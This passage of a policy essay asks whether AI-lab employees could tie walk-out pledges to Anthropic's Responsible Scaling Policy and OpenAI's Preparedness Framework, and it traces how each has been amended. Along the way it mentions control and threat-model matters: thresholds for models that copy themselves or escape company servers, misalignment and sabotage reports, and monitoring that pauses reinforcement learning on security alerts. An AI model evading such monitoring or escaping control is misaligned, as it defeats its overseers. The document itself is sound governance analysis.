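GovAI agrees that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that it had reached higher thresholds. But it also thinks that dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. It argues that an actual pause could have shown that the company took the danger seriously and prompted others to act. Karnofsky thinks that a company pausing alone in the current political climate would look deluded and encourage its rivals.

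Karnofsky describes the pressure as an insider but gives no case in which it produced a false finding. Two cases suggest that labs can resist it. Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 protections when it was unsure whether they were necessary, and OpenAI declared that Astra had reached its Critical cyber threshold. But neither finding ended the project. Anthropic already had the protections it needed, and OpenAI was planning to release Astra with stronger safeguards. A finding that obliged the company to stop, or led many of its staff to walk out, would be a harder test.

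A made-up example illustrates how a pledge might discourage a lab from declaring that a model has crossed a safety threshold. Suppose the lab has no safeguards ready for that threshold and is unsure whether the model has crossed it. If the lab declares a crossing, it loses 20 units through delay. If it says nothing, it loses 100 units through accidents and lost trust if the model has crossed, and nothing otherwise. A lab that cares only about these losses will declare a crossing when it thinks the chance of one is above 20% (20 ÷ 100). If declaring also sets off a walk-out that loses the lab another 40 units, it will wait until the chance is above 60% ((20 + 40) ÷ 100).

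If signatories walk out only when they discover that the lab has kept quiet about a crossing, the extra 40 counts against silence, and the lab will declare at about 14% (20 ÷ 140). If they would discover the crossing only half the time, it will declare at about 17% (20 ÷ 120). Karnofsky's argument therefore applies most strongly to a pledge that relies on the lab's own findings. If signatories make the findings themselves, the lab has less reason to distort its conclusions but more reason to restrict what signatories can see.

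The choice of safeguards matters too. A lab that can build the required safeguards in time can avoid the consequences that way, which is roughly what happened with the ASL-3 filters, but a lab that can't will be tempted to deny that it needs them. Employees who accept this argument should choose demanding safeguards that the lab could realistically build, and require ones it couldn't build only when they want the work to stop.

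Two of Karnofsky's other objections apply even if employees write the red line themselves. He thinks that pausing alone could be right in some circumstances, but has little confidence that anyone can specify those circumstances in advance, since so much depends on politics and on what evidence would persuade others. Signatories have the same difficulty, though they could limit the damage by letting the pledge expire after a year and keeping any stoppage short. He also opposes slowing down responsible developers when others won't slow down, and a walk-out at a single careful lab could have that effect. Requiring signatures at every leading lab, as the LessWrong proposal does, would reduce this risk but make the pledge less likely to take effect.

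A pledge might address a weakness in Karnofsky's alternative. Management controls performance reviews and decides how much a missed goal matters, but people who want a pledge worry that management will choose badly. Karnofsky accepts that nothing in the new RSP forces Anthropic to write good reports or roadmaps, and says such policies depend mostly on having employees who take them seriously. Those employees could promise something milder than resignation, such as a joint public statement or a refusal to work on one model. These actions would hurt the lab more than embarrassment would, but much less than a long pause, so they would give it less reason to hide its findings.

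### A line in the signatories' own words

An independent pledge could name the danger, the missing safeguard and the people who will decide, without mentioning the lab's framework. Here is an invented example:

> I will stop all work on making my employer's models more capable, for at least three months, if the company lets an AI system do most of the research for its next model before outside experts have examined how staff would notice and stop that system if it disobeyed them. The experts must have no financial tie to the company and must have published their conclusions. We will elect seven signatories in advance to decide whether this has happened, and five must agree. My promise takes effect once 100 colleagues have signed, and it lapses after one year.

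If the red line depended on a review panel's verdict, the company couldn't avoid triggering it by editing its policy or declaring that a model was below a threshold. The line would also address the danger described in the employees' letter and require a review that a lab could arrange. The signatories would all act on the panel's verdict, so they would not split over the evidence, but a mistaken verdict would lead all of them into an unjustified walk-out.

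The wording is still much less precise than it looks. "Most of the research" could refer to code, experiments or decisions, and a model might write nearly all the code while people chose every experiment. Anthropic has had years to define automated research and still finds it difficult. Signatories would also lose a text that all their colleagues already know. They could borrow definitions from elsewhere. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024), for example, proposes six capabilities that might deserve commitments in advance. But Karnofsky says he had begun advising Anthropic on its RSP at around that time, so even this source isn't fully independent of the labs.

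Evidence would be harder to get as well. Labs report on their own thresholds and have no duty to say whether they have crossed a red line their employees wrote. The panel would depend on what its members and other signatories saw at work, and might be unable to show outsiders its evidence without breaching confidentiality. Managers could then dismiss the walk-out as based on a rumour, and colleagues who had not signed could not easily check.

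Managers could also accuse the signatories of changing the rules, since staff might stop work over a rule the company had never accepted, even if it had kept every promise in its framework. Publishing the pledge well before any dispute would weaken this accusation, because nobody could claim that the signatories had invented the rule afterwards. But managers could make the accusation again if the signatories changed the wording at each renewal. Early publication might also put pressure on people to reveal that they had signed, and many would rather not. In a July 2026 copy of the "Pacing the Frontier" signatory list, akrolsmir (2026) counted 267 anonymous names among 1,134, almost a quarter, though the petition committed nobody to stop work.

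## How Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has changed

The first version of Anthropic's RSP lasted 392 days. After the rewrite of February 2026, four amendments followed, each 27 to 43 days after the previous version. An employee who signed a pledge in March 2026 that referred only to "the RSP" would have been relying on a fifth text by mid-July, counting the February rewrite as the first. Some of the changes removed a line that such an employee might have counted on, and others gave staff or outsiders more information or more say.

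### Version 1.0: an implied pause

The September 2023 version graded both Anthropic's models and its protections by AI Safety Level, and required each model to have protections that matched its level. Anthropic wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outpaced its safety procedures, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Employees could have turned that sentence into a pledge almost word for word.

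After a year under the policy, Anthropic reviewed its compliance and found four shortfalls. It had finished one round of tests three days late. It had replaced the placeholder tasks for testing a model's autonomy without first amending the policy, which could be read as requiring an amendment. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step. In one area, the tests were not designed to establish the sixfold safety margin the policy mentioned. Anthropic judged that all four shortfalls posed minimal risk.

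A pledge to walk out over any breach of the RSP would therefore have taken effect within the first year, partly because of a three-day delay, but a pledge limited to training past a threshold without the safeguards would not have. Weak tests matter for the narrower pledge too, because a lab that doesn't draw out a model's full ability may not notice that it has crossed a threshold.

### Version 2.0: an overall case instead of fixed tests

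In October 2024, Anthropic changed how it would decide when models needed stronger safeguards, but kept its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate ones. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes a changelog with Anthropic's reasons.

Under version 1.0, a model that could copy itself and keep running without human help automatically required stronger protections. In version 2.0 Anthropic turned this threshold into a "checkpoint", at which it would test the model further and speed up its work on stronger safeguards. Anthropic explained that it had set the original threshold partly as a stopgap while it worked out what the threats were, and that it no longer thought these abilities, at the level first set, called for ASL-3 protections. An employee who most feared self-copying models would have lost the trigger for a pledge. Anthropic also added a threshold for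 AI speeding up AI research, which an employee more worried about that could have used instead.

Anthropic also stopped specifying its tests in advance and instead had to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. It argued that fixed tests could miss new dangers or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. The change made compliance harder for signatories to check, because assessing an overall case takes more judgment than comparing a score with a pass mark. But it also put the burden of proof on the company, which is why Anthropic turned on ASL-3 in May 2025 without having shown that the model was dangerous.

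The longest gap between full assessments grew from three months to six. The six months refer to accumulated improvements made to a model after its main training. The policy also requires an assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute, which combines computing power with the efficiency of the algorithms. Anthropic said the shorter interval had led teams to put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing. That may be right, but signatories could have waited up to three months longer to learn that a model had become dangerous.

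The ASL-3 safeguards also became less specific. Anthropic replaced its list of particular technical measures with a description of the result its protections had to achieve. In exchange, it introduced written reports on capabilities and safeguards, and provided for internal critics and outside experts to comment on its assessments.

### Two amendments in spring 2025

In the first two versions of the policy, Anthropic promised to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one. It dropped this promise in version 2.1, on March 31, 2025, because capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". It promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds each time it upgraded its safeguards.

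The old promise was useful for a pledge because it made the company choose its next test before it had a model that might fail it. An employee could also have checked whether the tests existed by the deadline, whereas it is much harder to show that a company has failed to reconsider something. Version 2.1 did add a threshold for helping moderately resourced state weapons programmes, and Anthropic split its threshold for AI research in two. The lower one concerned a model that could fully automate entry-level research, and the higher one concerned a dramatic acceleration in progress.

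Six weeks later, on May 14, Anthropic amended a footnote about which attackers the ASL-3 Security Standard had to stop. Until then, the footnote had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from this requirement, meaning very capable employees working for a foreign state, willingly or not. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic activated ASL-3 on May 22.

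Anthropic reasoned that the main weapons danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It argued that these people were more likely to get around a model's filters than to steal the model, and that few employees would be capable of stealing it. This is a reasonable argument, but the amendment also settled a disagreement among staff, which Karnofsky has described, about whether the standard covered skilled employees with access to model weights. Anthropic chose the easier reading, which excluded them. It is unclear whether the company could have met the stricter reading on May 22. Staff who had pledged to stop work if ASL-3 security didn't cover insiders would have had about a week to notice that the company no longer claimed it did.

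### Version 3.0: the end of the unilateral pause

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower research threshold, but added that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to explain in writing what risks the model posed by pursuing aims of its own and how the company had reduced them. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway.

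Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy, while it was struggling to show that it had not yet reached a threshold. The timing doesn't prove that the approaching threshold caused the change, since Karnofsky had been pushing for a rewrite for a year.

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause. More precisely, the company replaced a promise about its own models with one that depends on its rivals. It argued that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

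Anthropic withdrew the old promise because it expected to have to choose between pausing and keeping its place in the race, though it acknowledges that "this situation has not yet arisen". This is discouraging for anyone planning a pledge, because the promise would have been most valuable in that situation.

Employees did gain something from version 3.0, mainly the Risk Reports and the Frontier Safety Roadmap. Alongside the rewrite, Anthropic expanded its channels for reporting breaches and gave staff an informal way to ask whether something might be a breach. Version 3.0 also includes a safeguard against using rivals as an excuse. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger others already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report, in addition to the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

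### The competitor clause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". In the April 2026 text, whose wording Anthropic kept in July, the appendix's three scenarios contain the only remaining promises to delay. In the appendix, "highly capable" means that Anthropic has concluded that a model crosses the threshold for automated AI research.

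| Scenario | What Anthropic must believe | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | To delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and to delay until it can |
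| General upleveling | There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

When Anthropic is ahead, its promise to delay lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Suppose it builds a highly capable model a year before anyone else, can't show that the risk is contained, and stops. If a rival announces four months later that it will have a similar model within weeks, Anthropic may resume, even if its safeguards haven't improved. It doesn't have to wait for such an announcement, because the promise depends on what the company believes about its lead, and the RSP doesn't define "significant".

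No scenario requires a delay in a close race where one serious rival has poor safeguards, because Anthropic isn't clearly ahead and its competitors don't all have strong protections. This is also when many employees would most want a pause. Anthropic says in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) that it "would strongly consider" pausing in situations the appendix doesn't cover, but that commits the company only to considering a pause.

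The definition of "highly capable" leaves another gap. A model could cross the threshold for novel biological weapons without crossing the one for automated research, and neither promise to delay would apply to it. In that case Anthropic still promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3, so an employee who cares most about weapons would do better to tie a pledge to those protections.

It would also be hard to tell when the appendix applies. Anthropic expects to often lack the information to know which scenario it is in. Employees would have even less information, since they would need to judge the progress and safeguards of other companies as well as their own.

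### Four amendments in under five months

The amendments between April and July 2026 attracted less attention than version 3.0, but several of them affect what a pledge could rely on.

| Version | What an employee might have lost | What an employee might have gained |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 (April 2) | A reading of the research threshold under which doubling researchers' productivity could have been enough | A clear statement that Anthropic may pause even when the RSP doesn't require it |
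| 3.2 (April 29) | Nothing obvious | The Trust may demand an outside review, must approve the reviewers and receives regular briefings |
| 3.3 (May 26) | A weapons threshold that a model could reach by significantly helping an expert-backed team | A lower bar for harm: comparable to COVID-19, where the earlier text had "far beyond" it |
| 3.4 (July 8) | Access to unredacted Risk Reports for all staff with regular clearance | Public notice of every redaction in a Risk Report |

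Version 3.2 made the clearest improvement. Previously, Anthropic only had to consult the Trust about outside reviewers. Now the Trust can call for a review even when management would prefer not to have one, although Anthropic may keep the result private.

On its website, Anthropic described the April change to the research threshold as a clarification that didn't significantly alter the policy, but in the changelog it conceded "some substantive changes". Version 3.0 had referred to compressing two years of progress into one, which some readers took to mean doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic specified that it meant doubling progress itself, which is harder to reach because twice the research effort doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress.

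The July amendment raised the threshold again. Under the April text, Anthropic compared the pace of progress only with the pace it would expect without much help from AI. In July it added a comparison with the fastest extended progress it had seen without such help, and a model now has to meet both tests. The April text also required only that continuing the trend "could lead to" even greater acceleration, but since July this must seem likely.

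Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, a week before the July 15 cutoff for the models covered in Anthropic's August Risk Report. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic reported that research was accelerating "by less than a factor of 2", but the evaluator METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the report's private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company had already crossed its threshold, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not crossed. There is no public evidence that the April wording would have produced a different answer, but with an estimate so close to 2, the choice of comparison could have decided it.

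METR's review also tests the suggestion that a pledge might count a reviewer's published disagreement as evidence. Signatories would have had to decide whether "plausible" was enough to stop work. METR had seen the private report, but Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from what METR published. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the missing material was important to METR's findings.

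Until July, every employee with regular clearance could read the same unredacted reports as the company's leaders, but now Anthropic has to show them to only 200 people. It explained that some information was both important to its risk assessment and too sensitive to share so widely, especially as the company grew. If 4,000 employees had regular clearance and Anthropic chose the 200 at random, a group of 100 employees who signed a pledge would include about five who could read the full report. The choice is presumably not random, and safety researchers may be more likely both to sign and to have access. Still, most signatories would have to trust a few colleagues who couldn't tell them everything they had read.

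The reports also became narrower. In April Anthropic promised to cover models used only inside the company if they posed significant new risks under any of its thresholds. By July it had limited that promise to risks from misalignment and automated research. If an internal model's main new danger was that it could help design a biological weapon, the reports might now not cover it until Anthropic released it.

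### A threshold met by expectation

Zinner found no announcement of a new version on Anthropic's policy page by November 12, 2026. But two days earlier, in a filing with the US financial regulator before its stock market listing, Anthropic reported the kind of finding that a framework-based pledge would depend on. It wrote that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold", referring to the threshold for automated research. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models. In the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before the filing, Anthropic wrote that it didn't consider that model to have met the threshold. Both statements can be true, since Anthropic may count the threshold as met if it expects progress to double, even before any existing model has caused this.

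The finding could easily have failed to trigger a pledge. If the trigger had been a statement in a Risk Report, the finding would not have met it, because Anthropic made the finding in a document for investors. If the trigger had been a finding about a particular model, signatories would have had to argue about whether one based on future models counted. It is also unclear whether the competitor clause applies, because Anthropic promises a delay only for a "highly capable" model that it has built or will imminently build, and it did not identify which future models it meant.

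Even if everyone had agreed that the threshold was crossed, that wouldn't have shown that any safeguard was missing. For this threshold, Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for threats, complete ambitious security research, and systematically test its models' alignment. The RSP doesn't say how soon after the crossing these measures must be ready. Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry are much stricter and include security against the strongest states, but it doesn't promise to follow them if other companies don't.

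One plan that is easier to check is for Anthropic's own staff and systems to be better at finding ways round its filters than the outsiders in its reward programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists a version of this goal, limited to chemical and biological weapons, with a target date of January 1, 2027. The company says it reached that goal on October 6, 2026, after comparing an automated system with several months of outside attempts. The result somewhat supports Karnofsky's view that setting achievable goals gets work done, though Anthropic set the goal and judged the result itself.

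A similar finding would have had a greater effect under version 2.2, when "dramatic acceleration" was a threshold with required safeguards and Anthropic was committed not to train or deploy without adequate ones. Anthropic would have needed to have those safeguards ready, change the policy or pause. It might also have been slower to make the finding. The episode fits Karnofsky's prediction that assessments would become more honest, though a single case can't show that the rewrite was the cause.

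Later that month Anthropic did slow down, but not because the RSP required it to. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that the company had paused general releases of new advanced models, had delayed the early training of its next model by six weeks, and would wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on its successors. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said the six-week delay was a precaution, not a response to a particular danger.

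In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes such steps as voluntary and hopes to formalise them over time. He also calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. A company can evidently be more cautious than its written policy requires. But staff who want to know when to stop work can't base a pledge on these steps until Anthropic puts them in writing, because the company could end them without breaking a promise.

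### Who can amend the policy

The board approves every change to the RSP and must consult the Trust, but doesn't need its consent. The Responsible Scaling Officer and the CEO propose changes together. The officer also interprets the policy, and so can resolve a problem with a clause either by interpreting it or by proposing to replace it.

Anthropic must list the differences in the changelog, but it can publish a new version on the day it takes effect, with no minimum notice period and no requirement to consult staff. Nothing in the procedure prevents the company from changing a threshold when a model is close to it, or changing a safeguard while it investigates a complaint that the safeguard is missing. An employee with a valid reason to walk out could therefore lose it overnight.

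The changelog at least makes amendments hard to hide. Anthropic recorded and explained even a one-footnote change in May 2025. Employees can find out what has changed, but generally only when it is too late to object.

### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that Anthropic broke important promises that people had relied on, and made it harder for others to trust or coordinate with it. He gives the company credit for announcing the change before it acted against the old policy. But he thinks that walking back a promise has a price even if the promise was a mistake or was never a firm commitment. Some observers, he reports, have concluded that labs' safety commitments are worthless.

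Karnofsky answers that Anthropic could always revise the RSP, and that the policy had always included a warning that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers weren't making similar ones. He expected the change to upset people, and concedes that they could easily have gotten the impression that Anthropic was binding itself.

Anthropic's own words support both views. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens by calling the policy a public commitment, and doesn't mention competitors in that sentence. Since the rewrite, Anthropic has described the earlier RSP as a commitment to keep risk acceptable "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". That description is hard to reconcile with the idea that the promise always depended on rivals. But the policy included an amendment procedure, which made it a weaker promise than it would have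 been without one, and anyone who read the whole document could have seen that.

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing the complaint that Anthropic broke its promise with the complaint that it withdrew it. Anthropic would have broken the promise if it had trained past a threshold without the required safeguards while the old text was in force, and there is no public evidence that it did. It did withdraw the promise. Withdrawing a promise openly is more honest than breaking it quietly, but it doesn't help people who have already acted on it, such as an engineer who turned down a job at another lab because Anthropic had promised to pause.

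Amodei writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and that many joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they rejected which practice it was, so that those companies will copy it. His account suggests that some people joined because of the RSP, though he doesn't say how many named it. A company that uses its safety practices to recruit people has less excuse for telling them they should have read the amendment clause.

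The dispute would have been a serious problem for a pledge in force in February 2026. Suppose its signatories had agreed to stop work if Anthropic "breaks its Responsible Scaling Policy". Those who agreed with thezvi would have thought they had to stop, while those who agreed with Karnofsky would have seen a permitted amendment. Reading the same public text wouldn't have settled the disagreement, because the pledge didn't say whether withdrawing a promise counts as breaking it.

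## How OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has changed

OpenAI has revised its Preparedness Framework once, far less often than Anthropic has revised its own. Version 2 replaced the December 2023 beta on April 15, 2025, and changed nearly every clause that a pledge could have relied on. OpenAI has been preparing another revision since August 2026.

| | Beta (December 2023) | Version 2 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
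| Levels | Low, medium, high and critical | High and Critical |
| Deploying a model | Only if it scores medium or lower with safeguards in place | At High, only if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| Developing it further | Only if it scores high or lower with safeguards in place | At Critical, not until OpenAI has specified safeguards, which must also work during development |
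| Timing of tests | Before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute more than doubles | Before deployment, and during development if OpenAI's forecasts justify it |
| Outside checks | Independent auditors check the test results | Outside testers take part if OpenAI thinks it warranted and they are available |
| Reports to the board | Monthly | When a board committee asks for them |

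### From four levels to two

Under the beta version of the framework, OpenAI scored each model twice in every risk category, once without safeguards and once with them. The second score decided whether the company could deploy the model. Employees could have turned this into a simple pledge to stop work if the company deployed a model that it had scored high or critical with safeguards.

In version 2, OpenAI dropped the separate score for a model with its safeguards in place. It classifies a model only by what it can do without safeguards, and may deploy a High model once it judges the safeguards good enough. So employees can't tell from the deployment of a High model whether OpenAI has kept its rule. They would have to assess the safeguards.

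OpenAI says it removed the Low and Medium levels because they played no part in its preparedness work. thezvi acknowledges the argument that every model would rate at least Low and everyone accepted releasing Medium ones. But he found the full scale useful for discussing how dangerous a model was. People who had signed a pledge could also have treated a move from Low to Medium as an early warning.

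The second score could seriously understate the risk, because OpenAI obtained it by repeating its capability tests on the model with safeguards. OpenAI now calls this approach "flawed". Suppose testers ask 100 questions about making a weapon, and the model answers 80 of them without safeguards but only 2 with them. The score falls sharply, but an attacker who gets round the refusals might still get all 80 answers. The beta did tell testers to look for the worst known case, which could have included such workarounds.

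Under version 2, OpenAI has to list the ways a harm could happen and show how well its safeguards work against each. The evidence might include how much effort testers need to get past a filter and how quickly the company fixes a known weakness. This is probably a better way to measure safety, but colleagues are less likely to agree on what a long assessment shows than on what a single score shows.

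### Thresholds that moved

The beta had four risk categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model counted as high in persuasion if it could match a "country-wide change agent", and OpenAI couldn't deploy such a model until safeguards brought the score down. Under version 2, no level of persuasive ability prevents deployment. OpenAI argues that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, and says it supports technical standards and state laws on tracing where AI-generated content came from. thezvi agrees that society has to respond, but doesn't think this relieves the company of responsibility.

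OpenAI also split up the model autonomy category. In the beta, a model was critical if it could survive and copy itself in the outside world while covering its own costs, escape from the company's servers, or do AI research on its own. OpenAI would have had to stop developing a model with any of these abilities until safeguards reduced the risk. In version 2, only the research ability still has a threshold. OpenAI says it doesn't yet understand the other dangers well enough to track them fully, so it studies them as Research Categories and may give self-copying a threshold later.

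One Research Category covers a model's ability to carry out a long attack without human direction. If a model has this ability and also reaches High in a tracked area, OpenAI lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a "potential response." Because the report is only a potential response, an employee could hardly accuse OpenAI of breaking its word if it chose a different one.

The threshold for automated research became harder to reach. The beta's example of a critical ability was a model that, without help, found and confirmed a method that halved the computing needed for the same result. A model might do that long before it met version 2's test of a superhuman research scientist or a sustained fivefold speed-up. Employees worried about runaway self-improvement therefore lost an earlier trigger for their pledges.

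The cybersecurity threshold moved the other way. In the beta, a model could reach Critical by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "across all software projects", which perhaps no model will ever do. Version 2 requires this only for "many hardened real-world critical systems". In September 2026, OpenAI designated Astra as its first Critical model and said it could exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems. That description matches the new wording better than the old, although Astra might still have qualified by the beta's other route, planning and carrying out new kinds of attack from a general goal.

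### Whether OpenAI stopped testing fine-tuned models

When version 2 appeared, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, complained that the company no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on specialised material, and it can bring out abilities that ordinary use doesn't reveal. For example, a model that gives mediocre advice on growing viruses might do much better after training on laboratory protocols.

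The two texts largely support Adler. In the beta, OpenAI said it would test "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector without any mitigations in place". In version 2, it tests a version of the model that rarely refuses, with the best available settings and supporting software, and adapts the tests to the access it expects attackers to have. It mentions fine-tuning only as an example of what it might do "if the weights will be released". OpenAI does not say in the change log that it has dropped the broader promise.

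Under a footnote, models that OpenAI itself fine-tunes from a model below the High threshold ordinarily need no additional safety measures unless the company has reason to think they have become significantly more capable.

OpenAI hasn't ruled out such tests. If it lets customers fine-tune an existing model, it may have to assess that model again. OpenAI could argue that attackers can't freely fine-tune a model without its weights, but they might steal the weights, which is why the framework also requires security controls. With narrower tests, OpenAI is more likely to miss that a model could cross a threshold after fine-tuning, and a pledge that depends on OpenAI's findings then wouldn't be triggered.

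### The marginal-risk clause

Version 2 has a clause about competitors in section 4.3, "Marginal risk", which means the danger a model adds to what other models already pose. If another developer develops or releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require in that capability area". The beta had no such clause, though the change log describes this part of the revision as a clarification.

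OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" what the other developer has done. It must also judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. Finally, it must keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer" and share information to support that claim.

Suppose OpenAI's filters let through 1 dangerous request in 100, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose filters let through 30 in 100. OpenAI could relax its filters until they let through 10 and still be more protective than the rival. It might argue that overall risk had barely risen, since anyone its filters stopped could use the rival's model. If the rival had no filters, almost any filter would be more protective, and the main limit on how far OpenAI could relax its own would be its own estimate of the overall risk.

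OpenAI must publicly acknowledge when it relaxes its safeguards, which is useful for a pledge because signatories would have a public statement to act on. Anthropic's promise to delay, by contrast, can lapse when the company merely stops believing that it has a significant lead. But OpenAI doesn't have to give advance notice, and the requirement doesn't specify what information the company must share or who will check it.

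OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using this clause. When its Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are good enough for a deployment, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including rivals' models. The framework doesn't require OpenAI to acknowledge this publicly. The group might therefore accept weaker safeguards partly because a rival had already raised the risk, and employees waiting for an announcement wouldn't see one.

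A pledge should also quote the framework itself, because OpenAI's announcement of version 2, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), mentions only rivals that release a dangerous system. The framework also covers rivals that develop one without releasing it.

### Who decides

The Safety Advisory Group only advises OpenAI's leadership (the CEO or a delegate). It cannot "filibuster", so leadership can decide without its advice. A committee of the board oversees these decisions.

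The CEO had the final say in the beta too, subject to the board, but version 2 drops some of the surrounding checks. Under the beta, leadership had to consult the board when appointing the group's members, the board received documents without having to ask for them, and a team that wanted to change the framework had to summarise the evidence for and against the change.

Leadership can reject the group's advice without breaching the framework. Employees who trust the group more than the CEO could instead pledge to stop work if leadership deploys a model against the group's advice. They can ask for a summary of the group's recommendation, so they would have some chance of finding out, although OpenAI can withhold highly sensitive information.

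### What version 2 added

OpenAI presented the revision as an improvement, with clearer priorities and "stronger requirements" for showing that safeguards work. Several additions would help employees hold the company to its commitments.

In the beta, for example, OpenAI listed security measures that a high-risk model "might require", such as restricting access to its weights. In version 2, it says it will require a longer list of measures for every High model, including round-the-clock monitoring, regular independent audits and approval by more than one person for changes to critical infrastructure. An engineer could tell whether some of these were in place.

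Version 2 also explicitly covers significant AI agents that OpenAI uses only internally. In it, OpenAI promises to publish test results and its reasons for major deployments, though it may redact them. The beta did not mention a channel for reporting suspected breaches, so employees whose pledge required them to report a breach before walking out would have had no procedure to follow.

Other changes reduced scrutiny. OpenAI replaced its yearly safety drills, in which staff would have practised responding to an emergency, with continuous testing of its safeguards. Continuous testing may be better at finding weak filters, but it gives managers less practice in deciding whether to stop a project.

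### The preparedness team

Constantin, writing for The Next Web, relayed the disputed Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team and divided the work among senior staff in existing teams, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks. OpenAI described the change as streamlining before its stock market listing, and nobody appeared to have lost a job. Constantin's main concern was that no single team now had an overview of all the risks.

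In its denial, OpenAI said that the leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. OpenAI and the newspaper both describe the work as divided by subject, so much of the dispute is about whether the people doing it still form a team.

The dispute could have mattered to a pledge under the beta, which required the Preparedness team to run tests, look for unknown dangers and send the board a monthly report. Version 2 doesn't mention a Preparedness team, so even if the Financial Times was entirely right, OpenAI could have disbanded the team without breaching the framework then in force, as long as someone still did the required work.

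### The rewrite of 2026

On August 18, OpenAI wrote that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company "will evolve" the framework to bring its safeguards together across training and deployment. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) described this more dramatically, reporting that the company was "rewriting the whole thing". OpenAI didn't give a publication date or say which thresholds it would change, but it said it intended to involve outside organisations.

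The same post described new rules for reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model is rewarded for succeeding at a task. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools during training or evaluation. If the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

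Employees could tie a pledge to this rule more easily than to the requirement to "sufficiently minimize" a risk, because staff who received the alert would know whether anyone had paused the activity. But OpenAI announced the rule in a blog post and could change it without amending the framework.

In version 2, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached a Critical level. It doesn't appear to have done so, because its post designating Astra as Critical linked to the announcement of the April 2025 version. Missing the update would not have broken a promise, since OpenAI had stated only an expectation, but it would have disappointed employees who had assumed that a clearer text would be ready by then.

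OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated September 28, proposes a further requirement that developers produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk used in other safety-critical industries. If OpenAI adopted this as a firm rule, employees could pledge to stop work whenever a run continued without the documents. It would be easier for them to check whether the documents existed than to judge whether the model was dangerous.

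OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and the guidelines "initial", so neither is a firm rule yet. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of models inside or outside the company. They recommend keeping tamper-proof records of what AI agents do, which could help settle a later dispute about whether the company had ignored a warning. OpenAI says it is "working on a framework to codify these practices", but does not make clear whether it means the next Preparedness Framework or a separate document.

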